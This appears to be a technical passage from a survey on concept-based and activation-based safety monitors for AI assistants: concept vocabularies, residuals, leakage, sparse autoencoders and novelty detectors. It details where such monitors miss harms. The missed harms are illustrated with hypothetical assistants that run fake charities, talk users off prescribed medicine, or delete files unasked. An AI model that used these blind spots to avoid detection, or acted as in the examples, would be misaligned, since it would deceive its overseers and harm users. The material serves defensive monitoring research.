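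The better verdict also depends on how bad each kind of error is and on the mix of cases. If missing a harmful case is w times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should compare w × hₚ with bₚ. With w = 10, the third profile should trigger an alarm, because 10 × 3 = 30 exceeds 27. Live traffic might contain thousands of honest shops and charities for each fake one, and an alarm for the first profile would then block all the honest ones. If harmful cases are more common in the labeled sample than in live traffic, the operator should reweight the counts before using them.

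A low result can be misleading when the sample is small. GAVEL's 23 concepts allow about 8.4 million profiles, so many profiles may occur only once in a few thousand conversations, and a profile that occurs once contributes no errors. If every conversation had its own profile, the formula would give zero even for random labels.

Adding a concept never raises the lowest possible error rate, and even a meaningless concept can lower it. Suppose "has an even number of words" splits the ten cases into one group with four harmful and one harmless, and another with two harmful and three harmless. The minimum number of errors drops from four to three. An operator should therefore test a new concept on fresh cases. The operator can also shuffle the labels at random and recompute the rate. If it is about as low as before, the sample is too small to support a conclusion.

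### Searching for conflicting pairs

Research on feature selection, the choice of which inputs a classifier needs, has long used the same idea. In *Consistency-based search in feature selection*, a set of features counts as inconsistent if at least two cases agree on all of them but have different labels. The aim there is to discard features without creating such conflicts. An operator can use the conflicts to find out what to add:

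1. Group the labeled cases by profile and keep the groups that contain both labels.
2. Start with the groups that cost the most errors, and pair a harmful case with the most similar harmless one.
3. Have a reviewer fill in both profiles by hand. If they now differ, a detector made a mistake.
4. Check both labels. If one is wrong, correcting it may remove the conflict.
5. If the conflict remains, ask the reviewer what distinguishes the two cases.

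The answer to the last question is a candidate for a new concept, but it still needs a detector and has to be added to the rules. The six harmful and four harmless cases form 24 conflicting pairs, but the reviewer may need to read only a few because one missing concept may explain them all.

The reviewer comparing the false charity with a real one might answer "misstates who receives the money". But if both assistants use the same words, no detector that reads only the conversation can tell them apart. The operator then needs outside information, such as a register of charities or the name on the bank account. Other pairs may differ in the order of events, which GAVEL's presence vector leaves out.

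### Models that predict only through concepts

Much of the research on incomplete vocabularies concerns concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. Such a model first predicts named concepts from an input x and then predicts a label from those concepts alone:

x → concepts ĉ = g(x) → label ŷ = f(ĉ)

A concept monitor has the same two stages, but people write the second stage as rules, whereas a bottleneck model learns f from labeled data. In what researchers call an intervention, a person corrects a concept the model got wrong and has it predict the label again. Most of the experiments use image classification. A common test set, CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with concepts such as bill shape and wing color.

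Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, give an example where the limit is easy to calculate. The CIFAR-100 image dataset has 100 classes, divided into 20 groups of five. If the groups are the only concepts, a model that knows the right group must still guess among its five classes, so its accuracy cannot exceed 20%. In their experiment, a bottleneck model reached 11% accuracy with the groups it predicted and 20% with the true groups. Perfect detectors would have added nine percentage points, and the remaining 80 points of error came from the vocabulary.

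### The completeness score

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score for how much of a model's performance a set of concepts can account for. They take a trained classifier and represent each concept as a direction in the activations of one layer. An input's concept score measures how strongly its activation points in that direction, and scores below a threshold become zero. They then train a small network to rebuild the activation from the concept scores alone, and pass the result through the classifier's remaining layers. The completeness score compares three accuracies:

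completeness = (accuracy from concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the full model − accuracy of guessing)

The first term in the numerator is the highest accuracy achievable by rebuilding the activation from the concepts. A score of 0 means that the concepts do no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means that they recover the model's full accuracy. If guessing gives 50% accuracy, the full model 90% and the concepts 70%, the score is 0.20/0.40 = 0.5. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) suggests labeling more concepts when the score is low.

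This score is closely related to the least error rate. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) contains a proof that, for one yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no prediction coded as +1 or −1, the accuracy from concepts is

½ + ½ × Σ (share of cases with this concept value) × |average prediction among them|

The same calculation works for profiles and labels. If the ten cases with a shared profile make up the whole sample, the average label is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. The accuracy is therefore 0.6, which is one minus the lowest possible error rate of 0.4.

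A single missing concept can reduce the score to zero. Yeh and colleagues show this with a label that depends on whether an odd or even number of concepts is present. For example, suppose an agent is wrong to delete a file without a request or to ignore a request to delete one. Users request deletion in half the cases, and the agent deletes files in half the cases, independently of the requests. Knowing only whether the agent deleted the file gives 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. Also knowing whether the user requested deletion raises accuracy to 100%. If both concepts were missing, a search that added one concept at a time might reject the first because it wouldn't improve accuracy on its own.

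Two definitions from information theory help separate a gap in the vocabulary from a gap in the input. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) calls a vocabulary incomplete if H(Y | C) > 0, meaning that knowing the true concepts C leaves some uncertainty about the label Y. For the ten cases, H(Y | C) is about 0.97 bits, close to the 1 bit of a coin toss. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) instead uses I(Y; X | C), the information about the label that the input X contains beyond the concepts. If a false charity's conversation is identical to a real one's, H(Y | C) is positive but I(Y; X | C) can be zero, in which case a better vocabulary for conversations would not help.

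### Adding a residual channel

If the concepts are incomplete, a researcher can add a residual channel, which is a set of extra numbers with no assigned meaning. The model learns to compute whatever values for these numbers help its predictions from the input, and it predicts the label from both the concepts and the residual. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, adding the channel raised accuracy from 11% to 60%.

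The improvement is evidence of missing information, but the operator can't tell from it what is missing. The residual channel may also duplicate information that the concepts already contain. Zabounidis and colleagues tested for this by changing one path at a time. They replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, then with the concepts of a randomly chosen image, and finally replaced the residual with a random one.

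| CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | Unchanged | True concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 11 | 20 | 1 | – |
| Ordinary residual | 60 | 72 | 59 | 2 |
| Residual trained to avoid duplication | 60 | 83 | 8 | 11 |

With an ordinary residual, random concepts lowered accuracy by only one point, so the model was hardly using its concepts. Correcting the concepts still raised accuracy to 72%, so a researcher who ran only that test might have missed the problem. The model in the last row had an extra training penalty on information shared between the concepts and the residual. It had the same overall accuracy but relied much more on the named concepts.

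### Putting names to the residual

In 2024, two groups tried to put into words what a model had learned beyond its concepts. Both used CLIP, a model that maps images and short texts to vectors in a shared space, with matching images and texts close together. A word's vector can therefore serve as a concept detector without labeled images.

In *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) start with a bank of named concepts and add a few randomly initialized vectors, which they train to correct the errors that the named concepts leave. They then replace the learned vectors one at a time, training each replacement to improve the predictions and to stay close to words in a large bank of nouns and adjectives. The final vectors should be readable as concepts.

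Before this process, their model confused honeybees with dragonflies and hawthorn fruit with peaches. It then found "nectar" and "rough", which separated the two pairs and which a person comparing the images might also have suggested. On CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, the model reached 88.0% accuracy with 237 initial concepts and ten discovered ones, close to the 88.6% of a classifier without a concept bottleneck. Across six datasets with expert-chosen attributes, discovery raised average accuracy from 58.1% to 70.1%. On CUB, accuracy rose only from 59.9% to 62.4%, against 72.1% without a bottleneck. Shang and colleagues say that it is hard to build a good bank of candidate words for such fine distinctions, and the method can only name a concept if the bank contains a suitable word.

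Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Explain via Any Concept*, search the weights of a trained classifier instead. Their classifier has one weight vector for each bird species, in a space aligned with CLIP's. They approximate this vector as a weighted sum of the user's concept vectors, and the residual is what remains. For example, if the species vector is (3, 4) and the only concept vector is (1, 0), the best approximation is (3, 0) and the residual is (0, 4). They then pick the candidate concept most nearly parallel to the residual, subtract the residual's component in that direction, and repeat until the residual is small.

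The user can change the concepts without retraining the classifier. The classifier itself reached 83.3% on CUB, compared with 79.9% for an ordinary network of the same type. The approximation reached 44.1% with a random 5% of a large bank of concepts, and 82.9% with 20%.

The names the search produces are less reliable than these accuracies suggest. For the yellow-breasted chat, a bird, the first concepts it found included "tree" and "melodious song", although a photograph cannot contain a song. Tan and colleagues suggest that such finds could inspire experts, but they acknowledge that countless combinations of vectors could rebuild the residual and that most would have no meaning a person could recognize. A monitor's operator should test a discovered name on new cases before relying on it.

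### Modeling concepts and residual together

In these designs, correcting a concept leaves the residual as it was, even if the two are related. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, address this in a model called Res-SCBM, published in October 2026. For each image, it predicts a joint Gaussian distribution over the concept scores and residual scores, including how they vary together. It then converts sampled scores to zeros and ones and predicts the label from both. When a person corrects a concept, the model also updates the related residual variables. For one concept and one residual variable, the rule is:

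new residual mean = old residual mean + (covariance / concept variance) × (corrected concept score − predicted concept score)

If the covariance is 0.5, the concept variance is 1, and a correction moves the concept score from −1 to 2, the residual mean rises by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If the covariance is zero, the residual stays the same.

Marcou and colleagues tested the model on CUB and on AwA2, which contains 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal. They made incomplete versions by removing most of the concepts. The nine that remained for AwA2 were black, gray, stripes, hairless, flippers, paws, plains, fierce and solitary.

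| Accuracy (%) | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 100.0 | 84.9 | 100.0 | 76.2 |
| Stochastic model without a residual | 71.3 | 49.0 | 91.9 | 68.4 |
| Res-SCBM, 20 residual variables | 71.8 | 68.2 | 92.8 | 91.8 |
| Ordinary network | 68.6 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 |

The residual added less than one percentage point when the concepts were complete, but 19 points on the reduced CUB and 23 on the reduced AwA2. An operator could test for completeness in the same way, by training the second stage with and without a residual and suspecting a missing concept if the difference is large. On the reduced AwA2, Res-SCBM also beat the classifier that received the true concepts, so it must have used information that the nine concepts lack.

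The first row shows the accuracy that perfect detectors would achieve. On the full CUB, the concepts completely determine the species, but the models that had to detect them from photographs reached only about 70% accuracy. Low accuracy alone therefore doesn't prove that the vocabulary is incomplete.

These figures also show a weakness in the completeness score, whose denominator depends on the full model. With the true-concept classifier supplying the accuracy from concepts and the ordinary network as the full model, the reduced AwA2 scores 0.82. The reduced CUB scores above 1, at 1.31, because the ordinary network is a weak reference, even though the 22 concepts clearly do not determine the species. An operator should therefore check the least error rate as well as the completeness score.

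Training affects whether correcting the concepts changes the prediction. Marcou and colleagues add a loss that penalizes wrong labels after a person has corrected every concept. Without this loss, correcting the concepts hardly changed the accuracy of a model with 500 residual variables. With it, corrections strongly improved the accuracy of models with 20 and 500 residual variables, and the model with 20 exceeded 90% on the reduced CUB once all the concepts were correct.

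Res-SCBM does not identify what its residual has learned. Marcou and colleagues leave discovering missing concepts to future work and note that the covariance between concepts and residual may be too weak for corrections to have much effect. The covariance matrix also grows with the square of the number of variables.

### Leakage

A model can use unnamed information even without a residual channel. Suppose the detector for "asking for payment" gives honest charities a score of about 0.91 and false ones about 0.94. With a threshold of 0.50, the concept is present in both, so no rule based on its presence can separate them. A classifier that receives the raw scores can learn a boundary at 0.925. It will then appear that "asking for payment" is enough to identify a false charity.

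Leakage occurs when a concept score contains information that the concept itself does not. Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025) developed separate measures for leakage about the label and leakage about other concepts in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. In Espinosa Zarlenga's notation, a score Ĉᵢ leaks information about the label if I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y), where Cᵢ is the true value of the concept.

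Large vocabularies make the problem worse. Shang and colleagues observe that if a model computes at least as many independent concept scores as an activation has dimensions, the scores determine the whole activation. This would hold even if the scores were for irrelevant words. Raw detector scores can therefore contain much more information than the vocabulary expresses, so a completeness test should use the same present-or-absent values as the monitor's rules.

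Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful because a model limited to an incomplete vocabulary will be inaccurate. On CUB with 22 concepts, a model with 500 residual variables reached 73.3% accuracy, while one trained to prevent leakage reached 47.6%. The two models detected the named concepts about equally well. They shared an average of 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species, nearly as many as two training runs of the non-leaking model shared. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" if the residual contains the missing information and each concept's information stays in that concept's score.

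Verghese and colleagues prove that these two conditions do not ensure that correcting a concept improves the prediction, even when the first holds almost exactly. In one version of their example, the right answer is C + 3U, where C is a named concept and U is a missing one, each 0 or 1. The residual records only whether U differs from the predicted value of C. Suppose C = 1 and U = 0, so the right answer is 1, but the model predicts C = 0. The residual then records "no difference", so the model computes U = 0 and answers 0, an error of 1. If a person corrects C to 1 and the residual stays the same, the model computes U = 1 and answers 4, an error of 3.

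In their experiments on CUB, Verghese and colleagues trained models to predict well after a person had corrected all 50 concepts. When they corrected the concepts one at a time in random orders, the average loss rose above its starting value at some point in 91.2% of the orders. Penalizing corrections that made predictions worse reduced this to 51.4% and made the worst increases much smaller. Less complete vocabularies tended to have more harmful corrections.

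The two papers disagree less than they may seem to. Espinosa Zarlenga had already noted that benign leakage alone does not guarantee useful corrections, because their usefulness also depends on how the model uses its concepts. A residual channel seems most useful to an operator as a test of the vocabulary or as a separate warning. If the channel became part of the verdict, an auditor could no longer tell from the rules why the monitor raised an alarm.

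### Complete for one set of labels

A vocabulary that is complete for one question can be useless for another. CUB's 112 concepts are enough to identify all 200 bird species, but every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, so an injured bird gets the same labels as a healthy one. A score computed from species labels would not show that the vocabulary has no concept for injuries.

The same can happen with harms. Suppose in five of the 50 conversations with no concepts present, the assistant persuaded users to stop taking prescribed medicine. The labelers had no category for this and marked all five harmless. Their profile contributes no errors, and the least error rate stays at 8%. If someone later relabels the five conversations as harmful, the profile contributes min(5, 45) = 5 errors and the rate rises to 13%, although neither the conversations nor the vocabulary has changed.

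The conflicting-pair search would not find these conversations before the relabeling, because the whole group has the same label. A residual channel would not be trained to represent the harm either, because its training objective is only to predict the existing labels. To find such a harm, an operator needs a signal that does not depend on those labels, such as the part of an activation that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

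## Reading the part of an activation that no concept explains

An activation usually contains much more than a monitor's concepts describe. The residual is the part left after subtracting what the known concepts explain. Computing it requires no labels of harm, unlike a residual channel in a bottleneck model, which learns from labels. It might therefore reveal a behavior that the people labeling the conversations had no category for. Some detectors instead look for unfamiliar patterns among known features, and can find behaviors that leave no residual.

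### The residual and its size

Let x be an activation and x̂ its reconstruction, the closest vector to x that a weighted sum of the known concept directions can produce. Then:

residual r = x − x̂

unexplained share u = ‖r‖² / ‖x‖²

Here ‖x‖² is the squared length of x, the sum of the squares of its numbers.

Suppose activations have only three numbers, and the monitor has two concepts: "asking for payment" in the direction (1, 0, 0) and "asking for personal information" in the direction (0, 1, 0). These directions are orthonormal, meaning each has length 1 and they are at right angles. The activation (3, 4, 0) is 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, so nothing is left over. The activation (3, 4, 12) has the same two concept scores but leaves a residual of (0, 0, 12). The activation's squared length is 9 + 16 + 144 = 169, and the residual accounts for 144 of that, so the concepts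 leave 85% of the squared length unexplained.

A monitor that records only the two concepts gives both activations the same profile, as it did with the real and false charities. The residual could distinguish the charities, but only if the model's activations for them differed.

Concept directions in a real model usually overlap, so the monitor has to fit all the weights together. Suppose the first direction is (1, 0, 0) and the second is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Measured separately, the activation (3, 4, 0) scores 3 on the first direction and 5 on the second. Adding the two contributions gives (6, 4, 0), because the overlap is counted twice, and the monitor would report a false residual of (−3, 0, 0). Fitting the weights together gives 0 and 5, which reproduce the activation exactly.

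### Why the residual needs a baseline

A short vocabulary leaves nearly all of an activation unexplained. GAVEL, for example, has 23 concepts. Its detector outputs probabilities, so an operator would first have to derive a direction for each concept, perhaps from the difference between average activations with and without it. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 23 directions account on average for 0.56% (23/4,096) of a random vector's squared length. GAVEL's vectors have 57,344 numbers, so 23 directions would leave 99.96% unexplained. Real activations are not random, but they also encode grammar, position and many harmless topics, which a vocabulary of harms doesn't cover.

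The operator therefore has to compare each case with ordinary ones. One way is to compute u for a reference set of ordinary conversations and then define:

novelty score = (u − average u in the reference set) / standard deviation of u in the reference set

If u averages 0.960 across the reference conversations, with a standard deviation of 0.005, a conversation with u = 0.975 has a novelty score of 3. One with u = 0.960 scores 0, even though the concepts leave 96% of its activation unexplained. The reference conversations should be different from those used to fit the directions, because residuals on the fitting data are smaller than on new data.

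### Sparse autoencoders and dark matter

A sparse autoencoder offers far more directions than a list of named concepts. Its encoder turns an activation into feature values, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its value and adds up the results. A common form of training minimizes:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature values)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features inactive. Raising λ usually reduces the number of active features and increases the residual. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) used some autoencoders with about 16,000 features for activations of about 4,000 numbers. On average, about 100 features were active at once.

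With a dictionary this large, the residual can be zero even when the vocabulary is incomplete. For example, if one feature has the direction (0, 0, 1), the autoencoder can reconstruct (3, 4, 12) exactly, but that feature accounts for 85% of the squared length and the monitor has no concept for it. An operator should therefore track both the features that no concept uses and the residual that no feature explains.

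Researchers call the part of an activation that a sparse autoencoder fails to explain "dark matter". In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how well a linear map could predict this residual from the activation in three open language models. If a dictionary lacks only the feature (0, 0, 1), the residual of (x₁, x₂, x₃) is (0, 0, x₃), which a linear map predicts perfectly. Errors that depend in a complicated way on which features are active are harder to predict this way.

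On activations not used to fit it, the linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the residual's variance, averaged over its coordinates. Predicting only the residual's squared length worked better, explaining 70% to 95% of the variance. In the middle layers, larger dictionaries with the same number of active features had a smaller predictable part, but the rest of the residual stayed about the same size. Engels and colleagues also trained new autoencoders on each part of the residual from one dictionary. These left unexplained 54% of the variance in the predictable part and 59% in the rest.

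They infer that the unpredictable part probably contains fewer features not yet learned. If so, an operator who investigates large residuals will sometimes find nothing to name. Larger dictionaries also did poorly on mostly the same passages as smaller ones, so some ordinary text will keep producing large residuals. An operator may need separate baselines for different kinds of conversation.

### Errors that come from the dictionary

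Part of the residual reflects how the autoencoder was fitted. The sparsity penalty pushes feature values down, so a reconstruction can be too short even when it uses the right features. Engels and colleagues found that reconstructions from one public set of autoencoders were about 10% shorter than the original activations, even though those autoencoders used newer designs that are less prone to shrinkage. If this shrinkage were the only error, the residual would be one tenth of the original activation, or 1% of its squared length. Shi and colleagues add that features that never activate contribute nothing to the reconstruction, so the dictionary is effectively smaller than it looks.

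How much of an activation a dictionary leaves unexplained also depends on its training text. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained autoencoders only on medical questions and answers, about 50 million tokens. These explained roughly 15% to 20% more variance than general-purpose autoencoders of the same size, and a linear map could predict less of their residual. A general-purpose dictionary might therefore leave large residuals on ordinary medical conversations. An operator of a medical chatbot could reduce this problem with a specialized dictionary, though it would probably do worse on other subjects.

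### What the published figures measure

Published estimates of dark matter range widely, partly because they measure different things. Shi and colleagues compare four of them:

| Model | Quantity | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | variance in the activations | at most 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | variance in the activations, extrapolated to an unlimited dictionary | 18.6% |
| An 18-layer model | influence from input to output that passes through residuals | 39% |
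| Claude 3.5 Haiku | prompts for which the researchers found no satisfying explanation | about 75% |

The last two figures have different denominators from the first two, so averaging or ranking the four would be meaningless. Even the first two come from different models and dictionaries, and the second is an extrapolation. It uses a formula in which a dictionary of n features leaves a share of 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317) unexplained. By this formula, a dictionary of 16,384 features leaves about 31% unexplained, one of about a million leaves 22%, and none would leave less than 18.6%. Nobody has measured a dictionary large enough to confirm that limit.

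A component's size can also be a poor guide to its effect on behavior. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that split the activation vector for a concept into two parts. The smaller part held only 6% to 7% of the variance. When the experimenters replaced it with the corresponding part for a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the larger part did so in only 5% of trials. A harmful behavior could therefore depend on a component too small to raise the residual noticeably.

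### ViM: the residual as an extra class

Much of the work on novelty scores concerns image classifiers. There the usual task is to detect images unlike the training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combined the residual with the classifier's own scores for each class, called logits. Their method needs no sparse autoencoder or retraining:

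1. Find the directions that best capture the training images' activations near the end of the network. For one network, the researchers kept 1,000 of them. Together these directions span the principal subspace.
2. For a new image, measure the length of the part of its activation outside that subspace.
3. Multiply this length by a constant α, so that on the training images it has the same average size as the highest logit. The result is the logit of an invented extra class.
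4. Convert all the logits to probabilities. The probability of the extra class is the novelty score.

Suppose α is 2 and a two-class classifier gives an image logits of 8 and 2. If the residual has length 3, the extra class has a logit of 6 and the novelty score is e⁶ / (e⁸ + e² + e⁶), or about 0.12. If the length is 5, the logit rises to 10 and the score to about 0.88. So the score rises with the length of the residual and falls with the confidence of the classification.

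Wang and colleagues tested the method on classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table shows the results for one of them, BiT, on four sets of unfamiliar images.

| Unfamiliar images | Average residual length | AUROC, residual alone (%) | AUROC, ViM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (species) | 4.65 | 76.8 | 89.3 |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 5.04 | 80.6 | 91.5 |
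| ImageNet-O (chosen to fool detectors) | 5.16 | 81.6 | 83.9 |
| Texture (surfaces and patterns) | 8.16 | 97.7 | 98.9 |

The residual alone worked better on inputs with longer residuals. It was almost perfect on textures, which look very different from photographs of objects, but much weaker on unfamiliar species. Adding the class logits made up for much of this weakness. A concept monitor has no class logits, so only the residual part of ViM applies to it directly.

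### SAID: comparing patterns of features

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, July 2026) presents a detector called SAID. It compares the pattern of active features with the pattern typical of the predicted class, and does not use the residual.

The researchers train a sparse autoencoder on each of several layers of a finished classifier. For every class and layer, they store the average feature values over the training images. When a new image arrives, the classifier predicts a class, and SAID computes the cosine similarity between the image's feature values z and the stored average μ:

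similarity = (z · μ) / (‖z‖ × ‖μ‖)

The similarity is 1 when the two vectors have the same direction, whatever their lengths. SAID averages this similarity over the layers and treats an image as unfamiliar if the average falls below a threshold.

The three-dimensional example shows how this differs from a residual score. Suppose ordinary conversations contain a request for payment or for personal information, but never both, so the two typical patterns are (5, 0) and (0, 5). The table compares each of four activations with the closer pattern, using only the two concept scores to calculate similarity.

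| Activation | Unexplained share | Similarity to the closer pattern |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0, 0) | 0% | 1.0 |
| (3, 4, 0) | 0% | 0.8 |
| (5, 0, 12) | 85% | 1.0 |
| (3, 4, 12) | 85% | 0.8 |

The second activation is a new combination of known concepts. It leaves no residual, so any residual score misses it. The third has a familiar pattern plus something that no concept explains, which the pattern score misses. An operator who can run both scores would detect either kind of novelty.

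When a concept monitor lacks a rule it needs, the rule is often about a combination of concepts, as with the dating-site assistant. That assistant's activation did not necessarily leave an unusual residual.

### How the two detectors compare on images

Karmacharya and colleagues ran SAID and ViM on a vision transformer and on ResNet-50, an older type of network, both trained to classify images from ImageNet-1K. The main test used eight sets of images from classes the networks had never learned, a situation called semantic shift.

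| AUROC (%) | ViM, transformer | SAID, transformer | ViM, ResNet-50 | SAID, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 92.7 | 98.6 | 99.2 | 99.8 |
| Textures | 90.2 | 95.3 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| Species (iNaturalist) | 97.2 | 96.4 | 88.4 | 92.0 |
| SSB-Hard | 70.7 | 72.6 | 65.2 | 64.3 |
| Average of all eight sets | 89.3 | 92.4 | 89.3 | 89.6 |

SAID clearly beat the seven older methods on the transformer, where the best of them averaged 89.4%, but had almost no lead on ResNet-50. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of feature patterns, because SAID used several layers of the network and ViM only one. Adding the intermediate layers improved SAID on every set of images. It also improved an older method that compares each image with its nearest neighbors in the training data.

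SSB-Hard contains classes that closely resemble those in ImageNet, and both detectors did poorly on it. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, SAID missed 83.8% of the SSB-Hard images on the transformer and 84.4% on ResNet-50. This is discouraging for a concept monitor, because the harmful conversations that a vocabulary fails to separate from harmless ones tend to be similar to them, as the false charity is to a real one.

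Unfamiliar inputs can also activate familiar features that don't apply to them. Karmacharya and colleagues had a language model label the features and judge whether the active ones fitted each of 400 images. The labels fitted familiar images more often than unfamiliar ones. If the wrong features reconstruct an unfamiliar input well, its residual will be small. *OOD-RL-Bench (2026)*, a framework for testing such detectors on systems that learn by trial and error, warns that flexible autoencoders can have the same problem. It advises against treating reconstruction error as the probability that something is abnormal.

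### From images to language models

The image results show that both kinds of score can detect unfamiliar inputs, but they are weak evidence about harmful behavior in chatbots. SAID lists its restriction to images as its most significant limitation. It also uses the image classifier's predicted class to get a pattern for comparison, and a chatbot has no obvious equivalent of that class. A photograph gets one score, but in a conversation the monitor has to combine scores from thousands of tokens, and averaging them can hide a brief signal, as in ActivationReasoning.

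Unfamiliarity is also harder to define for a large language model than for an ImageNet classifier. ImageNet has a fixed list of classes, but a large language model is trained on much of the internet, including many descriptions of fraud and abuse, so a scam may be forbidden and still resemble the training data.

Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of score on six language models in September 2026. They fit the detectors on safe data only, then measured how well the scores separated safe from unsafe inputs. They grouped the safe data into clusters with similar feature values instead of by predicted class. Their feature-pattern score keeps the features that are most often active and adds up their differences from the center of the nearest cluster. Their residual score is the length of what remains when the reconstruction from an autoencoder adapted to that cluster is subtracted from the activation.

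The table also includes two other methods for comparison. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation is from the average, allowing for how much activations normally vary in each direction. The supervised probe was trained on labeled unsafe examples.

| AUROC | Feature pattern | Residual | Mahalanobis distance | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.896 | 0.892 | 0.993 |
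| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 | 0.912 | 0.913 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.914 | 0.993 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.843 | 0.990 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 0.904 | 0.901 | 0.983 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.756 | 0.982 |

The feature-pattern score did better on two models and the residual score on four, once by only 0.002. The residual score performed within 0.004 of the Mahalanobis distance on four models, so on those the autoencoder added little to a much simpler method.

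The supervised probe beat all three in every comparison. The other scores are meant for behaviors without labeled examples, and an AUROC of about 0.9 is promising for a detector built without any unsafe examples. Chen and colleagues report near-optimal performance when the detectors also used a small sample of unfamiliar data, 1% of the total, to adjust each cluster's scores. But an operator has no such sample of a behavior that nobody has noticed.

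### Unusual text and harmful text

A high novelty score is a reason to look at a conversation, but it is poor evidence of harm. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, defined an "energy score" that combines both kinds of novelty:

energy = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σᵢ zᵢ × ln((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

In the first term, s is the median squared error on the training data, so an ordinary residual contributes about 1. In the second, zᵢ is the value of feature i and pᵢ is the share of training examples in which it was active. A feature active in 1% of examples adds 4.6 times its value. A feature active in half of them adds nothing, and a more common feature lowers the score.

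The researchers trained a small language model on simple children's stories, then gave it other kinds of text. The stories had an average energy of 527.9, which rose to 568.7 when half of the words contained a typing error. Modern poetry scored 558.0 and Shakespeare 600.4, so the detector gave a harmless play a higher score for unusualness than stories with errors in half their words. Such text may be less unusual for a model with broader training, but typing errors also raised the average on Llama 3.1 8B, from 771.8 to 858.9 when 80% of the words contained one.

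Different scores also rank different text as unusual. On stories with errors in 20% of the words, Suresh and colleagues found almost no correlation between the energy score and either the Mahalanobis distance or a score based on the model's uncertainty. So if an operator has people review the most unusual conversations, the choice of score may largely determine which ones they read.

Harmful text can also look normal if the reference set contains similar text. If the operator used the 50 conversations with no detected concepts from the completeness example, the baseline would include the five with harmful medical advice, and further advice of the same kind could receive a low novelty score. Computing the residual requires no labels, but the operator still has to decide which conversations are ordinary when choosing the reference set.

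## Finding an unnamed category in live traffic

Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, searches its customers' conversations for kinds of harm that its guard model has never learned. Its system, SESG, compares the text of each conversation with the guard model's training data and doesn't use activation residuals. SESG treats a conversation as novel if it is unlike everything in that data, harmful or harmless. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*. SESG has been Sangfor's main way of updating the guard model since April 2026.

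The guard model labels each conversation as harmful or harmless and adds a broad category and a reason. It has no explicit rules, so a harm that its training data never covered is the counterpart of a missing concept. Three of the updates in the paper dealt with harms that were new in content but ordinary in wording:

- Territorial misinformation makes false claims about which country a place belongs to. One example asks about hot pot in Chongqing and assumes that the city is in South Korea.
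- Physical-harm misinformation gives confident safety advice that is dangerous, such as switching on an exhaust fan during a gas leak.
- Gambling facilitation promotes gambling or coaches people in it. One example asks which betting method is "more scientific" for a dice game.

One of Sangfor's ten broad categories already included violations of territorial sovereignty. But the training data had no examples of this particular kind of violation, and the guard model missed most of them. As with "harmful request" in PL-Guard, listing a broad category did not ensure that the monitor recognized everything the category covers.

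### Distance from the training data

SESG looks for new categories in five steps:

1. An embedding model turns the text of a conversation into a vector. Texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions.
2. SESG finds the ten training examples with the most similar vectors and averages their cosine distances from the conversation. The cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity.
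3. If this average, the novelty score, is above a threshold τ, SESG keeps the conversation.
4. It groups the conversations it has kept into clusters.
5. When a cluster reaches 30 members, human reviewers decide whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what people talk about, or noise.

Suppose six of a conversation's ten neighbors have a similarity of 0.9 and four have 0.8. Its novelty score is (6 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.2)/10 = 0.14. A second conversation whose ten neighbors all have a similarity of 0.6 would score 0.40. With τ at 0.25, SESG would keep only the second conversation.

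This method is simple, but some evidence suggests that a more elaborate one would not help. In *Text-ADBench*, Xiao and Fan (2025) compared ways of finding unusual texts. When the embeddings came from large language models, deep-learning detectors did no better than older methods such as comparing neighbors. The quality of the embeddings mattered much more than the choice of detector.

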